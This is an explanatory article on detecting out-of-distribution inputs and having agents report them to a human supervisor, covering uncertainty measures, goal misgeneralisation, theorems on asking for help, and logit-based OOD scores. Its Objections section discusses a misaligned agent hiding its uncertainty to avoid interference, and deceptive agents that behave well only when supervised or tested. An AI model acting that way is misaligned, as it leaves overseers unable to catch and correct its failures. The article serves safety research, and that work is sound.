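# Detecting Inputs Outside an Agent's Training and Reporting Them to a Human Supervisor

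## Inputs outside an agent's training, and how they cause failures

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an AI system is in a situation unlike those in its training. Researchers study it for image classifiers, robots, vehicles, game-playing programs and language models that use tools. A system that recognises such a situation can also tell a person that its behaviour may be unreliable. Detection is difficult because a learned system usually produces an output for every input, and the output may look no different when the input is unfamiliar.

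On 20 June 2026, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, came upon heavy smoke hiding a fire scene with no traffic cones around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), a filing by Zoox to the US road-safety regulator, the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while attempting to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a "teleguidance tactician", a Zoox employee. Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (2026) includes a correction from the company that teleguidance is not remote control. Zoox identified no injuries and found no similar events. It recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles, as Reuters reported in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), and released new software on 15 July. The filing describes the defect as software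 that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. It does not explain why the software failed, since Zoox left blank the fields for the cause and for any warning that can occur, and did not mention training data.

The taxi is an agent, an AI system that chooses actions over several steps. The tactician acted as its supervisor, the person who receives an agent's warnings and can advise it or take over. In some experiments, a second model fills this role. In Zoox's chronology, the tactician appears only after the vehicle had stopped, too late for advice to keep it out of the scene.

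A distribution shift is a difference between an agent's training data and the data it encounters in operation. For the supervisor, this is a training-operations mismatch, meaning the system is working in conditions its training did not prepare it for. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines a shift as a difference between training and operation in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct outputs Y. Nobody knows either distribution in full, and a supervisor sees one situation at a time, so practical work focuses on single inputs. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those the training process produced, and in-distribution if it resembles them.

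Some inputs are more familiar than others, so a warning system computes an OOD score, a number meant to rise as inputs become less familiar, and sends a warning when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that trigger a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Researchers use the AUROC to judge a score without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For agents, they also measure the ask-for-help rate, the share of steps or episodes in which the agent hands a decision to the supervisor. While it waits for an answer, the agent can take a fallback action, something low-risk such as stopping.

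### What can change

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. The usual example is a vision system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The contrast and brightness are different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also list more mundane causes, including a blurred camera, fog thicker than the designers anticipated, and a temperature module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit.

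A semantic shift introduces categories that were absent from the agent's training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle when "bicycle" is not among the categories it learned. No label available to the system is correct, so it should make no prediction, as Yang and colleagues argued in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Nightfall calls for a different response because the correct label is still available, although the system chooses the wrong one more often. Hodge and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar object can share its texture or shape with a familiar one, which makes it hard to detect for any algorithm that relies on such features.

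Because agents act, they also face a shift that pure classifiers do not, called changed dynamics, in which the same action has new effects. For example, a car brakes exactly as before, but its tyres grip less. Formally, the change is in P(s′|s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from "sensory" anomalies, which change what the agent observes but not how the world works. Confusingly, the paper calls changed dynamics "semantic". "Changed dynamics" is the safer name because a bicycle and a slippery road pose different problems for a detector. The bicycle is visible in the image, whereas the loss of grip may show only after the car has braked.

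Many of these changes persist. A smudge on a robot's lens, an example from Nasvytis and colleagues, makes a run of readings wrong in a related way rather than at random. Sometimes the agent itself causes the change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained with rewards for chopping down simulated trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the program was unskilled, plenty of trees remained. As it improved, it usually cut them all down and then faced a bare landscape, with which it had little experience.

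### Lack of knowledge and plain chance

An agent can be unsure of the right output for two reasons. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on a coin landing heads and 50% on the Swahili word *kichwa* meaning "head" rather than "tail". The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the situation. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, which a dictionary would supply.

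A single probability does not show this difference, and neither does calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. If someone is well calibrated, the answers they give with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A person who guesses at a long series of coin tosses and a long series of two-choice Swahili questions, always claiming 50% confidence, is well calibrated on both.

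One common way to separate the two is to ask how far the models that still fit the training data disagree. Write θ for one such model and H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Then

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the output y. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, which counts as aleatoric. The last term, the mutual information between the output and the choice of model, measures how much the models disagree and counts as epistemic. For a coin known to be fair, the only model predicts 50/50, so the full one bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. For *kichwa*, suppose two equally likely models remain, one that assigns probability 1 to "head" and another that assigns probability 1 to "tail". Neither model has any uncertainty of its own, so the full bit is epistemic.

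More training data of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty by ruling out some of the models that fit the earlier data. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty in a fair coin's next toss, which stays at 50/50 however many tosses came before. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, measured both effects. They trained a network to estimate the distance of every pixel in a photograph, using a quarter, half or all of the training images in the Make3D dataset. They then tested it on other Make3D images and on NYUv2, a separate collection of indoor scenes.

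| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

On familiar images, epistemic uncertainty fell by almost two thirds as the training data grew, while aleatoric uncertainty hardly changed. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar indoor scenes than on familiar images, and aleatoric uncertainty was not, which is the behaviour a warning system needs. But the fully trained network's epistemic score of 4.87 on unfamiliar images was lower than the quarter-trained network's 7.73 on familiar ones, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the same network's scores on familiar inputs. The extra data also has to be relevant.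 In a companion experiment on labelling street scenes, using four times as many street images reduced epistemic uncertainty for streets from 1.96 to 1.36 thousandths, but it rose from 10.9 to 11.8 thousandths for indoor scenes.

The distinction is less firm than the table makes it look, because it depends on what the agent can measure. A new sensor can reduce uncertainty that would remain even with many more images from the old one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is available, so apparent randomness becomes something the agent could learn. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly describes aleatoric uncertainty as something that additional measurements can reduce but more data of the same kind cannot.

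Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a case where only two possible models remain and they flatly contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining. A third definition depends on how much training data lies near the input, which the case doesn't specify. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to researchers using the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two concepts.

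The practical objection is stronger. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. Kendall and Gal had similarly found that their two measures differed when averaged over whole datasets but ranked individual pixels by reliability in much the same way. A warning system has to judge individual inputs, so the label "epistemic" is not enough reason for a supervisor to trust an estimate.

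Estimates of uncertainty normally assume that new data comes from the same source as the old. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens to a careful estimate of a coin's bias if somebody swaps the coin, or if a new rule allows a toss to count as "invalid". The estimate was sound for the old coin but does not apply to the new one. A distribution shift is this kind of swap. Epistemic uncertainty may rise when it happens, as it did in the depth experiment, but the mathematics of the estimate does not guarantee it.

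### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Hodge and colleagues use a map of regions to distinguish inputs outside the training data, inputs outside the specified conditions, and inputs on which the model errs. The largest region, W, is the world, meaning everything the system could encounter. Inside it is the operational design domain, C, the conditions in which the designers have specified that the system will operate safely. The model's coverage, M, only approximates C and leaves part of it uncovered, chiefly because it is hard to collect enough data. Within M are gaps, B, where the model errs because of its structure or how it was trained.

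Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C because the specification doesn't include it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but may fall outside M if the model didn't learn it. A third sign belongs to B. The specification includes it, but the model failed to learn it because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to work poorly for this sign. More pictures of it might not have helped.

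An alarm based on unfamiliarity, such as a detector that only compares inputs with the training set, could miss a type B gap because the input can look ordinary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples of confident failure from the test set of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The classifier labelled one image "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88%. Hodge and colleagues count type B gaps as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, which is a broader use of the term than "unlike the training data".

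An agent can also handle a new input well, and Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "OOD" (out-of-distribution) and "unsafe" as synonyms. But when an input falls outside the conditions that the agent's safety argument assumed, the argument no longer gives assurance that the agent will behave safely.

Where a failure falls on this map affects how it is repaired. The Zoox filing describes two kinds of remedy for heavy smoke, though it does not assign smoke to any of the regions. Zoox strengthened its operational measures for keeping vehicles away from active fire scenes, which narrows the conditions they meet. It also made an update that, in the words of NHTSA's report, "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke, which improves the system within those conditions.

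### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An agent that fails in unfamiliar conditions may simply become incompetent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a capability generalisation failure. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In their best-known example, an agent learned to run to the end of a game level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after the experimenters moved the coin.

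Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past the obstacles but kept following that bot from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe that it was losing points. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

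Anyone watching the stuck agent can tell that something is wrong, but the agent that follows the bad guide moves just like one that is working properly. A viewer who doesn't already know the correct order or see the score can't tell that it is failing. Shah and colleagues use "goal" here to describe behaviour. They require only that the agent's behaviour fit some other task well, and don't assume that the agent represents a goal internally or desires anything.

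Observing an agent during training also does not show which of two goals it has learned if both call for the same behaviour there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger as a shift from training situations where the goals almost never call for different behaviour to operating situations where they almost always do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version. It considers two goals that have identical best policies in every training situation, but where the best policies for the wrong goal do very badly by the intended one in some other situation. If a training process guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training, it may produce an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues expect the frequency to depend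 on what is easy to learn with a given method, since a stand-in goal is often simpler than the intended one or brings more frequent reward.

Asking a human for input can itself be the wrong goal that an agent learns. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic examples, each of which required asking the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?" before answering. A supervisor who treated such questions as a sign of caution would have misread the model's behavior.

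A very slight change can also separate the two goals. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. Only the ratio of keys to chests had changed, so a detector for unfamiliar objects would have found none.

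## The case for having the agent report unfamiliar inputs

Anyone who knew that keys had become plentiful could have corrected the key-collecting agent in a sentence. People often hold knowledge of this kind and get no chance to use it, which is why an agent might usefully report unfamiliar inputs. The argument has six premises:

1. Failures that first appear in operation often come from a difference between training and operation.
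2. These failures are often silent.
3. The agent processes every input, and a supervisor cannot.
4. Epistemic uncertainty tends to rise where training data was thin.
5. A report can reach the supervisor before the agent acts.
6. The supervisor may know something that the training data could not settle.

If all six hold, an agent that reports high epistemic uncertainty gives its supervisor a chance to prevent failures that nobody would otherwise notice in time.

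Much of this case was made a decade ago. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) wanted a model in new conditions to perform well often and to recognise when it was performing badly, so that it could act conservatively or ask a person. They called asking people a natural response, but warned that it may be unclear what to ask and that there may be no time to ask. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) worked on robots that can get into states they cannot reverse without help, for example by pushing an object off a table. Such robots normally need constant monitoring, and the researchers aimed to have them request help only when they needed it. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut (2026) made this a general approach to AI safety, which accepts that distribution shift will happen and trains agents to notice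 it and act cautiously when they do.

### How well the premises hold

Plaut blames distribution shift because developers presumably would not release a system that behaved badly in training. If it behaves badly in operation, something has probably changed in between. He cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He also cites US accident investigators' finding that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

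These cases show that such failures happen, but not what share of all failures they make up. Plaut also lists exceptions. A failure may have occurred in training but gone unnoticed because it was rare, or the developers may have noticed it and found it acceptable. Several agents can also cause harm together even if each behaves safely on its own. Reporting unfamiliar inputs would probably not catch any of these failures.

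The reverse inference, from an unfamiliar input to a failure, is weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, points out that no general rule links a larger distributional difference to a greater risk. The risk depends on which features changed and whether safe behaviour relied on them. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) similarly pairs individual causes of shift with individual safety problems. A supervisor should therefore expect some warnings about inputs that the agent would have handled well.

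The evidence that systems fail without warning is partly anecdotal but easy to believe. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings, did very poorly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. Some of the researchers had seen this in systems they trained. They also imagine a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for a doctor.

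Silent failures are a reason to have the agent report unfamiliar inputs, but they also make those reports harder to produce. If an agent fails silently because it is confident, its confidence cannot be used to detect the failure. The warning has to come from another quantity, such as the distance between the input and the training data, or from signs of uncertainty inside the agent that do not appear in its final answer.

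A supervisor who checked every action could catch some silent failures without any report. Amodei and colleagues doubt that this is practical, since an agent may take too many actions for a person to review, or act too quickly for a person to judge. The agent already has to process every input, but a separate program running alongside it could do so too. The difficulty of human review is therefore a reason to have an automatic alarm, but it does not settle whether the agent itself should produce it.

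The alarm's success depends mostly on the claim about epistemic uncertainty, which is the weakest of the six. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, uncertainty rose on unfamiliar scenes, but only on average across many images. In Plaut's experiments with the game in which the coin moves, several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random. He describes uncertainty as a useful proxy for distribution shift, especially when nobody outside the developer can compare an input with the training data, as with most large language models.

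Recognising failure can be easier than avoiding it, which gives the premise some support. Amodei and colleagues discuss methods that estimate only how often a model errs on new, unlabelled data. Such a method could work even on data that looks nothing like the training set, because it would only have to output a high error rate. However, these methods also need assumptions, such as that certain errors are independent.

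A score that depends only on the input is available before the agent acts, whereas evidence of failure usually arrives afterwards. Changed dynamics, such as a loss of grip, are an exception. Even an early report is of little use if the supervisor has too little time to respond. A person can have time to rescue a quadcopter that makes a mistake high above the ground, but may not if it is flying near a wall. Amodei and colleagues list finding safe actions for the agent to take while it waits as one of the main difficulties of human oversight.

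### The coffee robot and the vase

Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface that held only mugs and ingredients. In operation, the surface also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the training data. A better learning method using the same data would not help, because the data does not contain the answer. The vase's owner knows the answer immediately. As with *kichwa*, models that fit the training data give different answers about the vase, and one reply from the owner settles which answer is right.

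Developers could put vases in the training data. Plaut agrees that broader training probably helps, and he cites Kärkkäinen and Joo, whose face classifiers performed better overall, and more evenly across groups, when trained on a racially balanced dataset than when trained mostly on white faces. Amodei and colleagues also report that training on many kinds of recordings helped a speech recogniser cope with new ones. But Plaut argues that nobody can cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment. The world also keeps changing, so an agent may meet something that did not exist when it was trained. Some gaps will therefore remain, though they may not be large or dangerous. For a robot in a closed warehouse, broader training might be nearly enough.

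One could also train an agent to generalise correctly from whatever data it has. Plaut acknowledges that AI systems often do so, but the vase example is meant to show that no system always can. The example is most convincing for a robot trained only on coffee-making. An agent built on a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases and about people who were upset when theirs broke. Plaut similarly notes that a situation can be unfamiliar relative to the last stage of a language model's training but familiar relative to the first. Such broad knowledge reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because the agent can know that people usually want their vases intact without knowing that this owner has been meaning to throw this one away.

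Under constant supervision, the agent would not need to judge its own ignorance, and the supervisor could catch confident mistakes that the agent would never report. Plaut objects that there will be too many AI systems to give each one a human supervisor, and that even a dedicated person may respond too slowly to check every action in advance. A second AI system could do the checking, but it might also generalise wrongly. This last objection is weaker than the others, because two systems that fail on different inputs can still catch many of each other's errors.

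Plaut claims that none of these approaches solves the problem, though he does not dismiss them. Asking for help does not solve it either, because it works only when the agent notices that it should ask. The other approaches complement asking for help. Broader training leaves fewer unfamiliar inputs to report, and occasional checks by a supervisor can reveal failures that the agent did not report.

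### When asking is worth the cost

An agent that asked about everything would be constant supervision under another name. A simple rule for deciding when to ask compares the expected harm that asking would avoid with its cost. Let p be the chance that the agent fails if it acts alone, H the harm that asking would avoid in that case, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

p × H > c

Suppose p is 0.02, H is 100 and c is 1, with H and c in the same units. Acting alone then carries an avoidable expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is more than c, so the agent should ask. The break-even chance of failure is c/H, or 0.01. If H were 20, the avoidable expected harm would be 0.4, which is less than c, so the agent should act alone.

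H is the harm that asking *avoids*, which may be less than the harm a failure causes. If the supervisor would prevent only half of the failures, H falls from 100 to 50, the product is exactly 1, and asking gains nothing. A poor estimate of p can also lead the agent to the wrong choice. If H is 100 and the true chance of failure is 0.02, but the agent estimates 0.005, it calculates an expected harm of 0.5 and acts. It then accepts an expected harm of 2 to avoid the burden of asking, which is only 1. An OOD score cannot be used directly as p, because it measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how likely the agent is to fail on it.

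The cost c includes the delay to other agents' questions as well as the supervisor's few seconds. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the first agent asks a question it could have answered by searching, it may delay one that only the person can answer. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on what the others need. Agents can reduce c by continuing to search while they wait and withdrawing a question if they find the answer first.

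Applying the rule requires an estimate of p. An agent can estimate p by trial and error when mistakes are ordinary, but when a single failure would be irreparable, a trial could cause the very failure the estimate is meant to help avoid.

### What the theorems on asking prove

A puzzle called "Heaven or Hell" shows the difficulty in its simplest form. An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent doesn't know in advance which is which, and it cannot go back. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which is fine when they can recover from any error. Here the agent can only guess, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward. A supervisor who knows the right action can solve the problem by answering one question.

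*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) studies how much help an agent needs in general. At each step t, the agent observes an input x and either chooses an action or asks the supervisor, whom the paper calls a mentor. The payoff μ is the chance that the chosen action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs for all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is the supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's own.

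To learn anything from the answers, the agent has to apply them to inputs it has not asked about. The paper calls the assumption that permits this local generalisation. If π(x) is the supervisor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The right side is a constant L times the distance between the two inputs, so if the agent faces x and copies what the supervisor did for x′, the added risk is at most proportional to that distance. For example, advice about an X-ray with a 3 mm spot should be nearly as good for one with a 3.1 mm spot.

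The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, or rules for choosing actions, and gives more weight to those that agree with the supervisor's past answers. At each step it picks a candidate and notes the action that policy recommends. Among the earlier inputs where it asked for help and the supervisor gave that same action, it finds the one most similar to the current input. If the distance between the two exceeds a threshold, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it acts. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how much each mistake can raise the chance of catastrophe at that step. With L at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.2, the increase is at most 0.02.

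As the agent runs for longer, its regret approaches zero and the number of questions it asks is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, an agent might ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so that the rate at which it asks for help falls from 1% to 0.1%.

This guarantee requires the supervisor's policy to come from a class simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the supervisor would certainly avoid one. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, where the right action in one section is unrelated to the right action in any other. An agent that seldom asks will never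 ask about most sections, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risk accumulates over enough steps.

The first paper measured only whether an agent avoids catastrophe. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), also requires the agent to earn reward, in an environment that never resets and that its actions can change permanently. It defines regret as the supervisor's total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same start. An agent that enters Hell in "Heaven or Hell" therefore loses a point at every later step. Some earlier work judged an agent only against what was still possible after its errors, so the same agent counted as successful, since all actions in Hell are equally good. The follow-up proves that both the number of questions and the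 regret can be sublinear, so the agent's average reward approaches the supervisor's while it asks less and less often. If the supervisor is mediocre, the agent's results may still be mediocre.

The frequency of the agent's questions can fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table uses this formula for a million steps and leaves out the bound's other factors, so it shows only the effect of n.

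| Dimensions n | Exponent of T | Questions in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 |
| 100 | 201/202 | about 934,000 |

A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers. The paper describes the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. One reason is that its agent starts with no knowledge and learns only from the supervisor's answers. The researchers expect that an initial set of data could improve the bounds considerably.

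Both results also assume that the agent can compute exact similarity distances between situations. The follow-up compares this to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has built. The distance must also reflect what matters for safety. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to be far apart. For the key-collecting agent, levels with spare keys would have to be far from levels with spare chests. The theorems therefore show that asking can work when an agent has a good enough detector, but they don't show how to build one.

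*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gets a related guarantee from epistemic uncertainty instead of distance. Its agent considers a very wide range of hypotheses about the world and returns control to a trusted supervisor when its uncertainty makes pursuing reward risky. The paper proves that the agent has sublinear regret relative to the best available supervisor, and that its own reward-seeking policy will not trigger any given low-complexity event before a supervisor has. Finding a version that a computer could run, even approximately, remains future work.

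### When nobody can answer

Plaut argues that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he recognises that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore asked what an agent can do without a supervisor. In each round, their agent either commits to its trained policy or abstains. The reward is 0 for abstaining and at most 1 for committing, but committing can also lead to a loss of any size. The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a fully familiar point, where committing is known to give a positive reward. It does not know how quickly its policy gets worse as that distance grows, and it learns nothing about this from rounds in which it abstains.

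An agent that tries out its policy before looking at the input can have infinite expected regret. Liaw and Plaut prove that this happens for some rewards if the agent always commits in the first round and very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. But caution can also fail. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every input lies at distance 1,000. The policy might earn 1 point every time, or it might lose 999, and the agent has no nearby inputs on which to test it. Committing even once risks 999 points, while never committing may mean giving up 1,000 points over the 1,000 rounds. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this situation.

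Their algorithm avoids both extremes by drawing a trusted region around the familiar point and always abstaining outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results there are bad enough to rule out a positive average reward. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. For a million rounds that is about 13.8, so if the reward falls by at most 1 point per unit of distance, a mistake near the edge loses roughly 14 points, which the agent can make up over a million rounds. The algorithm achieves sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, but it performs worse when inputs are often distant or have many dimensions.

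This guarantee also relies on exact distances, on rewards that never drop suddenly as inputs change, and on inputs drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The last assumption is a serious limitation for an agent meant to cope with distribution shift, because unfamiliar conditions often persist from one input to the next and can change again during operation. Abstaining also requires a safe fallback action, and the agent still does not learn what its owner wanted. A coffee robot that stops whenever it sees a vase will not break anything, but it will not make coffee either. Still, the idea of abstaining does not depend on the theorem, and in one of Plaut's experiments language-model agents became safer when they were instructed to quit risky tasks.

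### Objections

An agent with its own aims would have a reason to report low uncertainty and never ask for help if it expected the supervisor to interfere. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably do this, but he treats asking for help as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after release. Designers should make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask, because the answer tells it more about what it is supposed to do.

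The reply is reasonable but narrows the claim, since it means a supervisor cannot treat a lack of warnings as evidence that an agent has the right goal. It also depends on training that produces the intended uncertainty, and an agent that asks readily in training might stop asking in new conditions. The theorems avoid this difficulty because the designer writes the rule for asking into the algorithm. A neural network that learns when to ask has to generalise that rule along with the rest of its behaviour. A detector that computes its score directly from the input would be harder for the agent to manipulate, although it would have less information about what the agent was about to do. The objection also applies to only some failures. Nothing suggests that the agent that ran past the coin was hiding anything, so the problem in cases like that is detection rather than honesty.

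Even an honest agent's uncertainty estimate may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the coffee robot's vision system learned to keep only the information it needed to find mugs and ingredients. The vase might then leave almost no trace in the robot's internal representation of the scene, and an uncertainty score computed from that representation would stay low. Amodei and colleagues raise the same worry about safety checks that rely on learned components, such as a check that uses the vision system to determine whether a route is clear. If the vision system is wrong about the route, the check may be wrong too. A separately trained detector would help to the extent that it errs on different inputs, but if it is trained on the same data, the two will probably share some errors.

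Finally, an agent that recognises unusual conditions may also recognise when someone is testing it. Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as itself a distribution shift, and as the one that leads a deceptive agent to stop behaving well. Language models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. An agent that can recognise tests could report unfamiliar inputs reliably when it suspected a test and less reliably when it did not.

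## Measuring unfamiliarity from the agent's own predictions

An OOD score based on the agent's own predictions requires the least extra computation, because the agent has to make predictions anyway. Some methods calculate the score from a single prediction. Others produce several predictions for the same input and measure how much they disagree.

### Scores from a single prediction

A network that sorts inputs into K classes first computes a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

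p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Four common scores use either these probabilities or the logits behind them. In the table, a higher score always means a less familiar input.

| Score | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_i | The network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i log p_i | The network spreads its probability more widely on unfamiliar inputs |
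| Maximum logit | −max f_i | The top logit is larger on familiar inputs |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_i) | Training has lowered the energy of familiar inputs more than that of others |

Suppose one input gives the logits (5, 1, 0) and another gives (2, −2, −3). Each logit is 3 lower for the second input, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both inputs get the same probabilities. The top class has a probability of about 0.976 and the entropy is about 0.13 in both cases, so neither score separates the inputs. The top logits are 5 and 2, and the energies are about −5.0 and −2.0, so both of these scores rank the second input as less familiar.

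*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case of this in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network gave one CIFAR-10 photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The researchers attribute the difference to training, which raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. The correct class dominates the sum in the energy formula, so the energy of familiar inputs tends to fall. Training does not guarantee this, because adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and the standard training loss does not penalise it. That loss also does not set the energy of inputs outside the training data.

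Softmax probabilities can rank inputs by familiarity even when their values are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's top probability averaged 91% on the noise, but real digits usually received even higher probabilities, so the AUROC was still 0.90. Detection was harder when unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper. A measure closely related to entropy performed about as well as the maximum probability.

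A network with hundreds of classes may assign a low maximum probability simply because two of them are similar. For this reason, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the maximum logit instead in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. This raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858 on Places365, a dataset with 365 types of scene. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the AUROCs of the two scores were almost equal, at 0.902 and 0.901. With one kind of random noise, however, the maximum logit did worse for an ImageNet classifier, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.89 for the maximum probability. On Places365, its AUROC was only 0.64 for images of new types of scene, which were the unfamiliar images most similar to the training data.

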